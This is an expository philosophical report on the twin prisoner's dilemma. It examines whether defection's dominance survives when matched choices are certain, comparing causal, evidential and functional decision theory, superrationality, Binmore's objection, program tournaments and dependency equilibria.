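# Which outcomes count in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and whether defection is still dominant

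## The dominance argument and the table behind it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to each other. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name, and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately invites to confess, come from the mathematician Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she believes and wants, the game is analyzed from one player's side, and the other player's move is a fact about the world that she does not know.

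Since the late 1970s, philosophers have argued about a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a psychological twin, someone who reasons as the agent does. If the twin is certain to choose as the agent does, the two outcomes in which they choose differently will not happen. Causal decision theorists say that a rational agent takes the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. They therefore hold the twin's choice fixed and recommend defecting. Evidential decision theorists recommend the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen, which here is cooperating. Logical decision theorists also recommend cooperating, but because they think an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone computes it. These theorists disagree about whether the dominance argument for defecting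 still works against a twin.

### The argument for defecting

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the twin case the following payoffs, which the rest of this report treats as standard. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only the row player's payoffs.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

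Two of these outcomes are matched (both players do the same) and two are mismatched (one defects while the other cooperates). The argument for defecting takes two lines:

- Suppose the other player cooperates. Defecting pays $1,001,000 and cooperating $1,000,000, so defecting is better.
- Suppose the other player defects. Defecting pays $1,000 and cooperating nothing, so defecting is better.

The other player must do one or the other, so she should defect. One act strictly dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state that the table lists, and defecting strictly dominates cooperating. (An act that is never worse and sometimes better dominates weakly, but with the standard payoffs there are no ties to worry about.)

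Game theorists describe the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with four letters: T, the temptation of the lone defector; R, the reward for joint cooperation; P, the punishment for joint defection; and S, the payoff of the "sucker" who cooperates alone. The game requires T > R > P > S, but the dominance argument uses only T > R and P > S. The remaining inequality, R > P, means that both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate, but it plays no part in the reasoning. A player need not know the other's payoffs, whether the other is rational, or how large any of the sums are. She also needs no probabilities, which is convenient when she has no idea what the other will do. But this causes the trouble with twins, because an argument without probabilities has no obvious place for the information that the two players are connected.

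### Why the table has four entries

A decision table has a row for each act available to the agent and a column for each state, a way the world may be. The states must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Each cell contains the outcome determined by its act and state together. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has two acts and the states are the other player's two moves, so the table has four cells.

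In game theory, every entry in the table belongs there without further justification, because a game's rules must set the payoff for each pair of moves before anyone knows who will play. A lottery's rules likewise fix the prize for a ticket that nobody buys. Decision theorists use the same table, but they also take each cell to represent a way things might go for a particular agent, given what she knows about her opponent.

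Dominance reasoning also needs a full table, because it compares outcomes within each column. If a column has an entry for defecting but none for cooperating, there is nothing to compare. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) includes this comparison in its conditions for causal dominance. The agent must be certain that she has no influence over whether some fact holds. Among the possible worlds where the fact holds, she must prefer every world in which she takes the favoured act to every world in which she takes the alternative, and she must have the same preference among the worlds where the fact does not hold.

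Suppose the fact is that the twin cooperates, and that no possible world contains a mismatched pair, where one of them defects and the other cooperates. Each preference then compares two sets of worlds, one of which is empty, so both preferences hold trivially. They hold just as trivially with the acts exchanged, so each act would dominate the other. This oddity does not arise in the problem for which Elga states the conditions, because every pair there occurs in some possible world. But anyone who applies the dominance argument to a twin who cannot choose differently needs to explain what the mismatched cells describe.

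Filling every cell is a convention that theorists sometimes depart from. When Elga splits his states more finely, some acts contradict some states, and he leaves the cells for those pairs blank.

### A dominance argument that fails

A student deciding whether to study for an exam takes passing and failing as her states. She finds that not studying dominates, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Schwarz assigns numbers to this case in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*.

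| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies** | 1 | −8 |
| **Does not study** | 5 | −2 |

Not studying comes out 4 better if she passes and 6 better if she fails. But this is plainly a bad argument for not studying, because studying affects whether she passes. Suppose she gives passing a probability of 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. The expected value of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

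All four outcomes are possible here, since diligent students sometimes fail and idle ones sometimes pass. So dominance can mislead even when every cell of the table is reachable. The most tempting diagnosis of the twin case, that the argument fails because two cells are out of reach, therefore looks at least incomplete. Whether dominance requires every cell to be reachable is a separate and harder question.

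The student can mend her table by choosing better states. Assume that nobody passes only by not studying. Then three possibilities remain, and her two credences fix how likely each is:

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studies** | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| **Does not study** | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The sums are still 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, but not studying no longer dominates, because studying does better in the middle column. States of this sort already include the influence of the act. David Lewis based his 1981 version of causal decision theory on them and called the fully specific kind "dependency hypotheses". Each is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does.

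In the prisoner's dilemma, the players sit in separate rooms and neither can affect the other. Causal decision theorists therefore take "the other player cooperates" to mean "the other player would cooperate whichever I did", and they give no credence to the possibility that the other player would cooperate only if I did. On that reading, the table needs no correction and defecting does dominate.

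### Three kinds of independence

The usual remedy for the student's mistake is to require that states be independent of acts. Schwarz distinguishes three things this could mean for a state \(s\) and an act \(a\).

*Logical independence*: all four combinations of \(s\) or not-\(s\) with \(a\) or not-\(a\) are logically possible.

*Probabilistic independence* means that the agent's credence in \(s\) given \(a\) equals her credence in \(s\), or \(P(s \mid a) = P(s)\). Learning that she will do \(a\) would not change her credence in \(s\).

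*Causal independence*: whether she does \(a\) has no causal influence on whether \(s\) is true.

Passing the exam is logically independent of studying, but not probabilistically or causally independent of it, so everyone can agree that the student may not use dominance on her original table. The theories disagree about tables that have causal or probabilistic independence but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not affect the second. Similarly, an agent's choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma is evidence about her twin's choice but does not affect it. Evidential decision theorists require states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, so they disallow the dominance argument whenever her own choice is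 evidence about the other player's. Causal decision theorists require only causal independence, which holds because the players are in separate rooms.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT), their version of logical decision theory, has a dominance principle analogous to the causal one. Their general definition of dominance compares two acts while "holding constant the rest of the world's state", and theorists of different schools hold different things constant. A functional decision theorist holds constant only what would stay the same if her decision function had a different output, which excludes the choice of a twin who computes the same function. She can therefore use dominance only when the columns of the table are independent of that output, and the columns of the standard table depend on it when the other player is such a twin.

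If neither \(s\) nor \(a\) has credence 0 or 1, probabilistic independence implies logical independence. In that case \(P(s \wedge a) = P(s)P(a)\), which is greater than zero, and the same goes for the other three combinations, so the agent thinks every cell in the table may happen. Causal independence does not guarantee this. Two machines running the same deterministic program on the same input can be causally unconnected, yet they cannot produce different outputs. An evidential decision theorist will therefore never apply dominance to a table with an impossible cell, but a causal decision theorist may.

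Some philosophers who agree with causal decision theorists about the classic cases still reject the causal dominance principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a close relative of the twin case, but argue from counterexamples that the principle is false. They base their defence instead on a principle about guidance and the maximization of actual value. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who reject causal decision theory, describe a case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* where they argue that the optimal action is causally dominated. A defence of defecting against a twin might therefore succeed even if the dominance argument fails, or fail for unrelated reasons.

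### One formula with three suppositions

Dominance is a shortcut, and the long way round is expected utility: the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if the agent performs the act. Evidential, causal and logical decision theorists all recommend the act with the highest expected utility, and they agree about what the outcomes are worth. Elga writes the evidential and the causal versions as a single formula in which only the probability function varies, and Yudkowsky and Soares do the same with FDT included. For a table of states, the versions look like this:

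| Theory | Expected utility of act \(a\) |
|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | \(\sum_j P(s_j \mid a)\; U(a, s_j)\) |
| Causal (CDT) | \(\sum_j P(a \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} s_j)\; U(a, s_j)\) |
| Logical (LDT) | \(\sum_j P(\ulcorner Q = a \urcorner \triangleright s_j)\; U(a, s_j)\) |

The sum runs over the states \(s_1, s_2, \ldots\). \(U(a, s_j)\) is the utility of the outcome in the cell for act \(a\) and state \(s_j\); with the standard payoffs, it is the number of dollars. \(P\) is the agent's credence. The remaining notation represents a way of supposing that she performs \(a\).

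In the evidential formula, \(P(s_j \mid a)\) is the ordinary conditional probability, \(P(s_j \wedge a)/P(a)\), which is defined only if \(P(a) > 0\). The agent supposes she has learned that she does \(a\) and revises her other beliefs accordingly.

The boxed arrow in the causal formula stands for "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". To evaluate this, she imagines the act being different, keeps everything the act does not cause as it was, and lets the effects follow. Lewis's version has no arrow and instead averages over dependency hypotheses \(K\), \(\sum_K P(K)\,U(K \wedge a)\), as the student's mended table averaged over its three columns. The two versions agree in the prisoner's dilemma because the other player's choice does not depend causally on hers, so its probability on the supposition of either act is \(P(s_j)\).

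In the logical formula, \(Q\) is the agent's whole decision algorithm, the corner marks turn "\(Q = a\)" into the proposition that the algorithm's output is, as a matter of logic, \(a\), and the triangle means "conditional on that logical fact". In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky lets \(Q\) output a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what she does. If a player observes nothing before she moves, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act, so \(Q\) can output an act here.

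For the student the three formulas give one answer, because her studying and her passing go together only through causation. The twin separates them, and some algebra shows where. Write \(p_C\) for the probability that the other player cooperates on the supposition that the agent cooperates, and \(p_D\) for the probability that the other player cooperates on the supposition that she defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth \(1{,}000{,}000\,p_C\) and defecting is worth \(1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,p_D\), so

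\[
EU(\text{defect}) - EU(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,(p_C - p_D).
\]

For a causal decision theorist, \(p_C\) and \(p_D\) are equal, so the bracket is zero and defecting is worth exactly $1,000 more however likely the other player is to cooperate. This is the dominance argument, which assumes that the columns get the same weights whichever row the agent is considering. An evidential or logical decision theorist uses the same four payoffs but may have a \(p_C\) larger than \(p_D\), and cooperating is better if the gap exceeds one in a thousand.

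The causal and logical formulas both require evaluating a conditional, and the logical one is harder to evaluate because it supposes something logically impossible, that an algorithm has an output it does not in fact have. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They note that researchers have a well-developed method for working out causal structure from observation and experiment, but none for working out which things depend on the output of a function. Yudkowsky replies that philosophers have often treated causal counterfactuals as self-evident too, so FDT is at least no more informal than CDT when CDT is treated that way. He also concedes that one existing formalization may be unable to model any setup more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. That setup covers an identical twin, but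 it is less clear how much the limitation matters for a twin who is merely similar.

### What it takes to admit an outcome

We can use the formulas to state precisely a recurring ambiguity in arguments about the twin. One side says that the mismatched outcomes are impossible and do not belong in the reasoning, and the other says that they are in the table. Both can be right, because "admitting" an outcome can mean at least three things.

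Counting an outcome can mean *listing* it, in the sense of writing down its payoff. We can do this without assuming anything about the world. For example, the rules of the game give a lone defector $1,001,000 even if nobody will ever defect alone.

It can also mean that the agent gives the outcome *positive credence*, \(P(s \wedge a) > 0\), and so thinks there is some chance that this act and this state will occur together. A player who is certain that her twin will match her gives both mismatched outcomes zero credence.

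It can also mean *counting* the outcome, that is, letting it contribute to the value of an act. An outcome counts when its state has a positive probability on the supposition of the act, whichever kind of supposition the theory uses.

In EDT, an outcome counts in assessing an act exactly when the player gives that outcome positive credence, because for any act she might perform, \(P(s \mid a)\) is above zero exactly when \(P(s \wedge a)\) is. In CDT, an outcome can count even if she gives it zero credence. For example, a player who is certain of a match but undecided might give credence 0.5 to both players cooperating, 0.5 to both defecting, and 0 to a mismatch. Her credence that the twin cooperates is 0.5, and for a causal decision theorist it stays at 0.5 when she supposes that she defects. Half the weight in her assessment of defecting therefore falls on the outcome where she defects and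 the twin cooperates, which she is certain will not occur. Defecting comes to 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, and cooperating to $500,000. With evidential supposition, the same beliefs give $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 for cooperating. In LDT, which outcomes count depends on what follows from the algorithm's having a given output, so a mismatch with a twin who certainly runs the same algorithm gets no weight.

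The causal decision theorist knowingly counts an outcome that has no credence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take a second box containing $1,000. Some people hold that when the prediction is certain to be right, the choice is simply between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal reply that an agent who takes one box is sure of her million but would still have done better by taking both. This reply counts the outcome in which she takes both boxes and the closed one contains the million, although that outcome has no credence. Counting such outcomes is reasonable in general, because anyone who deliberates compares what she will do with things she will not do, and an agent already certain of cooperating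 still needs some value for defecting. EDT has trouble supplying that value, since probabilities conditional on an act are undefined when the act has credence zero. Yudkowsky and Soares state the evidential rule so that it excludes such acts.

An outcome may have no credence because the agent will not choose the act, in which case it would be strange to ignore it. Or it may have none because the act and the state cannot occur together, whatever she chooses. Even philosophers with causal sympathies disagree about whether outcomes of the second kind should count. Sandgren and Williamson (2020) object to evaluating acts by what would happen if one did something one is determined not to do. They propose a Selective Causal Decision Theory that keeps the motivations of CDT but departs from it in deterministic cases. Elga describes their theory as excluding combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses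 that are thought to be inconsistent with the laws of nature.

The dominance argument has to list the mismatched outcomes, because each of its two comparisons includes one. The question is whether those outcomes must also have positive credence or can count without it, and if they can, why. The answer may depend on why the players choose alike, which can be anything from common rationality to a shared program or a law of nature. To find out, we can vary that link while keeping the payoffs nearly constant.

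## Two strangers who are both rational

Suppose the two players have never met, cannot communicate, and have nothing in common except that both are rational. Each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this about them, and so on indefinitely. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. The dominance argument does not depend on it, since the argument applies to any opponent. But several writers have thought that common knowledge of rationality is enough to make cooperation rational, even for such players.

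### The symmetry argument

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport put forward an argument of this kind in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), and the philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version of it in 1977 and again in 1985. With the standard payoffs, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The game is symmetric, so both players have the same options, payoffs and information.
2. Both players are rational, and this is common knowledge.
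3. A given problem has only one rational answer.
4. So both players will do the same thing, and the mismatched outcomes will not occur.
5. Of the two matched outcomes, joint cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and joint defection pays $1,000.
6. So each player should cooperate.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares the players to two good students who work out the same sum and so get the same answer. He adds that Rapoport did not press the argument strongly and later supported a different solution to the dilemma. Davis was more committed to the argument and, according to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), tried to show that rationality prescribes cooperation under certain conditions.

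The best-known version comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about the dilemma in his *Scientific American* column and called the players "superrational" (*Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, 1983). According to Demski's wiki entry on the term, Hofstadter coined it to avoid fighting over the definition of "rational", and he never published a full theory. In Fourny's (2017) description, a superrational player assumes that another superrational player will pick the same strategy as she does, so she considers only the diagonal of the table, where both players' strategies match.

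Hofstadter tried a version of the dilemma on twenty people. Most of them defected, including Martin Gardner, who had written about Newcomb's problem in 1973. Their answers suggest that someone who meets an intelligent stranger should not be confident that the stranger accepts the symmetry argument. They do not refute the argument itself, which is about players who know that everyone involved reasons correctly.

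The step from reasoning alike to acting alike also needs an assumption about randomizing. Two players who toss coins can adopt exactly the same strategy and still end up in a mismatched cell. Suppose each cooperates with probability \(q\), independently of the other. Then each expects

\[
1{,}000{,}000\,q^2 + 1{,}001{,}000\,q(1-q) + 1{,}000\,(1-q)^2 = 1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,q,
\]

which is highest when \(q = 1\). So with the standard payoffs superrational players would still cooperate outright. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in some prisoner's dilemmas both players can do better by mixing than by always cooperating. In a symmetric game this happens when the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs exceeds the reward for joint cooperation. If we raise the lone defector's payoff to $3,000,000, for example, the best shared strategy is to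 cooperate about three times in four. This is worth roughly $1,125,000 to each player, and the players mismatch about three-eighths of the time. Symmetry therefore supports, at most, the claim that both players will adopt the same strategy. It takes the standard payoffs, or a ban on randomizing, to turn this into a choice between two matched outcomes.

### Does the argument assume what it must prove?

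Suppose there is one rational answer and both players will find it. If that answer is to defect, both will defect, and their rationality rules out joint cooperation as well as the mismatched outcomes. If it is to cooperate, joint defection is ruled out in the same way. Either way, only one outcome is possible. The symmetry argument relies on the players' rationality to exclude the mismatched outcomes, but it still counts both matched outcomes as possible, which is inconsistent with that rationality.

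A player who has not yet worked out what is rational may regard both matched outcomes as possible, but being unsure of the rational answer does not mean that she can choose what it is. Suppose one of Howard's two students is unsure whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 418. She knows that two good students will write down the same number. If someone offered both of them a large prize for writing 418, she would still have no reason to think that 418 is correct.

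A defender of the argument can reply that what it is rational to do, unlike a product, depends on what one stands to gain. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* quotes a passage that helps the defender, in which Hofstadter says that his letter to the participants demanded reasoning and did not really allow choice. He claims that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead everyone else to cooperate too, because he is no different from them as far as rational thinking goes. He denies that this involves "any mystical kind of causality". On this version of the argument, the player considers what would happen if reasoning led people to cooperate and what would happen if it led them to defect. She would get $999,000 more in the first case.

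This comparison makes sense, but to get a recommendation from it we also need the premise that an answer to "what is it rational to do?" should be judged by what happens when everyone who reasons correctly gives that answer. Causal decision theorists reject this premise because they hold one player's choice fixed when they evaluate the other's. The symmetry argument is not circular in the crude sense of having "cooperate" among its premises, but a causal decision theorist can accept that the two players are alike and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

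Hofstadter's comparison resembles the one in logical decision theory, since both suppose that a process of reasoning has an output it may not in fact have. But logical decision theorists have weaker grounds for linking the choices of strangers than those of twins. Functional decision theorists say that two systems are subjunctively dependent when they compute the same function, and two people can both be rational without doing that. They might reach the same answer by different methods, as when one student does long multiplication and another uses a calculator. If the first student's method had given a different answer, the calculator's answer would not have changed.

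### The fallacy of the twins

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that two rational players will choose alike in this game. But we reach that conclusion by first working out what a rational player does. It doesn't limit what a player is able to do, so we can't use it to remove outcomes from the table before working out which act is best.

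Suppose that cooperating is the one rational answer, and that Alice is thinking about defecting against Bob. Bob is rational, so he cooperates. If Alice defects, she departs from rationality, but Bob's being rational doesn't imply that he would depart from it with her. She would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so cooperating was not her best act after all. If defecting is the rational answer instead, Bob defects, and Alice would get nothing instead of $1,000 by switching to cooperation. Joint defection is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing her own while the other player's stays the same. It is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

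Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, makes a similar point about two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, who each serve one year if both stay silent. If Andrea accepts the symmetry argument and expects Bryan to stay silent, she should notice that she can avoid that year by confessing. Collins concludes that her decision to stay silent is unstable. A superrational player would object that Andrea is assuming Bryan will stay silent even if she changes her mind, when the question was whether she is entitled to assume that.

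I think this objection is weak when the players are strangers. Andrea expects Bryan to choose as she does only because they are both rational. If silence is the rational choice, then confessing is irrational, and because she knows Bryan is rational, she should expect him to stay silent even if she confesses.

Binmore also argues that if the mismatched outcomes were unavailable, the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma. The players would be choosing between a million dollars each and a thousand dollars each, which is an easy choice. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez similarly claims that a player who is certain of a match is playing a different game. Binmore's argument rests partly on his view, quoted in Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that payoffs only record choices. On this view, giving a lone defector a higher payoff than a joint cooperator just means that the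 player would defect if she knew the other was going to cooperate. If she could never defect against a cooperator, it is unclear what that payoff would record.

This is a reasonable way to define a game, but it doesn't settle what a player should do. The standard payoffs are sums of money, not records of choices. Even if we read payoffs as Binmore does, they describe only what Alice would do if she knew Bob's move. She would defect if she knew he was cooperating, and also if she knew he was defecting. We need a further principle to conclude that she should defect when she doesn't know his move. An evidential decision theorist rejects that principle when Alice's act is evidence about Bob's. Binmore (2006), in *Why Cooperate*, asks what a game theorist can do except look for the best reply to the strategies the other players have chosen. Someone who thinks her choice is correlated with her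 twin's will answer that this is only one way to evaluate her options.

### Does Binmore's reply apply to copies?

Howard's paper describes players whose similarity has nothing to do with being rational. He imagines a tournament of computer programs in which each program receives its opponent's full text as input. The idea came from Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their complete programs) written on their foreheads.

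One might expect a program to simulate its opponent and then choose a reply, but two programs that both try this will fall into an infinite regress. Howard's alternative, MIRROR, merely checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own. It cooperates if so and defects otherwise. He proves that such a program can exist by printing one in BASIC. In a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five copies of a program that always defects, where every player meets every other player once, the totals with the standard payoffs are as follows:

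| Program | Against its own copies | Against the other type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 4 × $1,000,000 | 5 × $1,000 | $4,005,000 |
| Always defect | 4 × $1,000 | 5 × $1,000 | $9,000 |

Two copies of MIRROR match because they run the same instructions on the same kind of input, and they would match even if the instructions were foolish. If one copy has a bug that makes it defect, so does the other, so Binmore's main objection does not apply to them. Alice could say that Bob, a stranger, would remain rational if she made a mistake, but an exact copy of a program would make the same mistake as the original.

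Howard considers the objection that two identical programs are effectively one individual and so are not playing a prisoner's dilemma. He replies that the programs could check only the subroutine each uses for this game. They could then differ in every other respect and still recognize each other, in which case we should count them as separate individuals, as we do with human twins. This seems right to me, though it leaves open whether a player should hold her copy's move fixed when she evaluates her own.

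The tournament doesn't refute the dominance argument either. MIRROR's opponents read its text before they move, so a programmer who submits a defector instead of MIRROR causes copies of MIRROR to defect against it. A causal decision theorist who expected to meet many copies of MIRROR would submit MIRROR too. The recognition is also so strict that MIRROR will defect against a version of itself with a few extra spaces in one line. Copies that cannot read each other are a harder case, because one program's text then has no causal effect on the other's move.

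### Matching without influence

Bonanno asks what a player has to believe to cooperate rationally. He counts a choice as rational if it is optimal given the player's preferences and beliefs. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Then cooperating is optimal given her beliefs, and anyone who calls her irrational has to find fault with those beliefs.

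The usual complaint is that they violate a condition of independence. Let \(O\) be the set of moves that she thinks the other player may be making, given what she has decided to do. Let \(O_x\) be the set of moves she thinks he may be making on the supposition that she does \(x\) instead. Independence requires that

\[
O_x = O \quad \text{for every act } x \text{ open to her.}
\]

If she has decided to cooperate and expects him to cooperate, then \(O\) contains only cooperation. Under independence, \(O_x\) must still contain only cooperation when she supposes that she defects. The player who believes in matching says that \(O_x\) then contains only defection.

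Bonanno shows that game theorist Robert Aumann's standard definition of rationality in games assumes this condition without stating it. The definition compares a player's strategy with the alternatives while keeping her beliefs about the other players fixed. Oliver Board (2006) instead let players have any beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently. On his definition, both players can rationally cooperate, and he proved that it coincides with Aumann's exactly when players believe that their choices are independent.

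Causal decision theorists treat the two players' choices as independent because neither player can influence the other. As before, they count the outcomes in which the players choose differently, even when a player is certain that those outcomes will not occur.

However, a mismatch may be impossible even if neither player influences the other. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green (1999), whose work Bonanno discusses, add a relation between possible worlds to the usual models of games. One world bears this relation to another if everything that happens in the first is consistent with the second's laws of nature. They use the relation to ask whether the laws could require two players to choose alike even though neither choice causes the other. They suggest that this is coherent, and compare it to the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen phenomenon in quantum mechanics, in which measurements on two distant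 particles are correlated although neither seems to cause the other. So the laws of nature could exclude a mismatch between two choices that are causally and logically independent.

Bicchieri and Green's example is of limited help with the case of two strangers. No law of nature forces two rational people to choose alike, and either could make a mistake. If there is only one rational choice, it may be contradictory to suppose that the strangers are both rational and choose differently, but there is no contradiction in supposing just that they choose differently. What Alice knows about Bob gives her reason to expect that they will choose alike, but it doesn't make it impossible for her to choose differently.

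Bonanno himself doubts that rational beliefs must satisfy independence. He points out that game theorists let a third person believe that two players' choices are correlated even if neither influences the other. In an example of Aumann's, a player thinks that two others will probably act alike because they went to the same business school, although she doesn't know what the school teaches and thinks they act independently. Bonanno sees no reason why one of those two could not believe the same about herself and the other. He concludes that the belief in matching may be far-fetched but need not be irrational.

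I agree that the belief can be rational, but a causal decision theorist can agree too. She can accept "if I cooperate, he will turn out to have cooperated" as a report of her evidence, while denying that he would have defected if she had. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of conditional an agent should use when deciding what to do. Bonanno is sympathetic to Keith DeRose's view that it is the ordinary indicative kind, as in "if I leave the office at four, I will not be stuck in traffic". Bonanno prefers models in which a player considers each of her acts before she has any belief about which one she will choose. On that approach, the belief that their choices will match bears directly on what she should do.

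### Correlated and dependency equilibrium

Equilibrium theory contains the same split. In a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are probabilistically independent, but Aumann introduced a more general concept in 1974 that allows them to be correlated. Imagine that the players agree on a joint probability distribution \(P\) over the four pairs of moves. A mediator draws a pair at random from \(P\) and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by doing something other than what the mediator told her. For the row player, this means that for every act \(a\) with positive probability and every alternative \(a'\),

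\[
\sum_j P(s_j \mid a)\,U(a,s_j) \;\geq\; \sum_j P(s_j \mid a)\,U(a',s_j),
\]

and the same must hold for the column player. Both sides use the probabilities conditional on \(a\), because the other player's part was drawn along with \(a\) and stays as it was if she deviates.

Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, proposes a different standard. In a *dependency equilibrium*, each player evaluates every act by the probabilities conditional on that act. When all the acts have positive probability, the condition is

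\[
\sum_j P(s_j \mid a)\,U(a,s_j) \;\geq\; \sum_j P(s_j \mid a')\,U(a',s_j).
\]

The only difference is that \(a'\) replaces \(a\) behind the bar on the right-hand side.

We can check Aumann's condition on the standard payoffs. Suppose the mediator tells a player to cooperate. The columns have the same weights whether she obeys or not, so, as in the causal calculation, she expects exactly $1,000 more if she defects. No correlated equilibrium ever tells anyone to cooperate, and joint defection is the only one left. The same reasoning excludes any strictly dominated act in any game. (Spohn's formula for Aumann's condition averages over the mediator's instructions before making the comparison. This is a weaker test, but here too a player gains by always defecting unless the probability that the mediator tells her to cooperate is zero.)

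Even a mediator who always gives both players the same recommendation cannot get them to cooperate. Suppose the mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends that both cooperate if it lands heads and that both defect if it lands tails. A player who hears "cooperate" is certain that the other player heard the same, and she can gain an extra $1,000 by defecting. The distribution isn't a dependency equilibrium either, because she expects $1,000,000 conditional on cooperating and only $1,000 conditional on defecting, so she isn't maximizing if she defects half the time.

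What about certain joint cooperation? Here defecting has probability zero, so the probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. Spohn deals with this by considering a sequence of distributions that give every outcome some positive probability and that get closer and closer to the proposed equilibrium. The proposal qualifies if the inequality holds in the limit for some such sequence. For \(r = 3, 4, 5, \ldots\), we can use these probabilities:

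| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | \(1 - 1/r - 2/r^2\) | \(1/r^2\) |
| **Defect** | \(1/r^2\) | \(1/r\) |

As \(r\) grows, the probability of joint cooperation goes to one. The probability of the mismatched outcomes shrinks faster than that of joint defection, so the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects, \(1/(r+1)\), goes to zero. The probability that he cooperates given that she cooperates goes to one. In the limit, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,000. The same is true for him by symmetry, so joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

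This result depends on the choice of sequence. If each player instead cooperates independently with probability \(1 - 1/r\), the distributions also approach certain joint cooperation. But now if one player defects, the other still almost certainly cooperates, so defecting is worth $1,001,000 in the limit. Spohn's definition requires only that some sequence work. So the certainty that both players will cooperate does not determine whether a player should be content to cooperate. That also depends on what she would expect of the other player if she defected, which differs between the two sequences.

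Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. In other dependency equilibria, each player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Both acts must then have the same conditional expected value for a player, which with the standard payoffs means that the other player's probability of cooperating is exactly 0.001 higher if she cooperates than if she defects. If each player cooperates with overall probability \(x\), which can be anything between zero and one, each has an expected payoff of \(1{,}000 + 999{,}000\,x\). So the concept permits cooperation without requiring it. Spohn argues for cooperating on the ground that no dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is better for either player than joint cooperation.

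Spohn acknowledges that dependency equilibria look causally mysterious. Bob's choice could depend on Alice's if he moves second and sees what she did, but two choices that each depend on the other seem to require a causal loop. He says he dismissed the idea for this reason when he first had it in 1982, and for many years he firmly defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. His eventual solution is that the two choices can have a common cause. Standard causal models of a decision treat the agent's act as having no causes, because she is about to settle it herself, so they cannot include a common cause of her act and someone else's. Spohn argues that an agent can reflect on how her own decision comes about and include its causes in her model of the situation.

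If that is right, dependency equilibria need not involve any causal loop. But some common cause must still make the other player's cooperation unlikely if one player defects, and it is not clear what this could be for two strangers who share only their rationality. If cooperating is rational, a player who defects has stopped being rational, but as far as she knows, the other player is still rational.

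## A replica who probably chooses as you do

The two strangers had only their rationality in common. Suppose instead that a player knows the other person well, and that over the years the two of them have nearly always made the same decisions. The other person is then a *replica*, someone who probably chooses as she does. The players still sit in separate rooms, and neither can affect the other. But she now expects their choices to match because of their past decisions, rather than a theory about what rationality requires. This evidence is imperfect, because either of them might choose out of character, so all four outcomes in the table are possible.

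### From Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma

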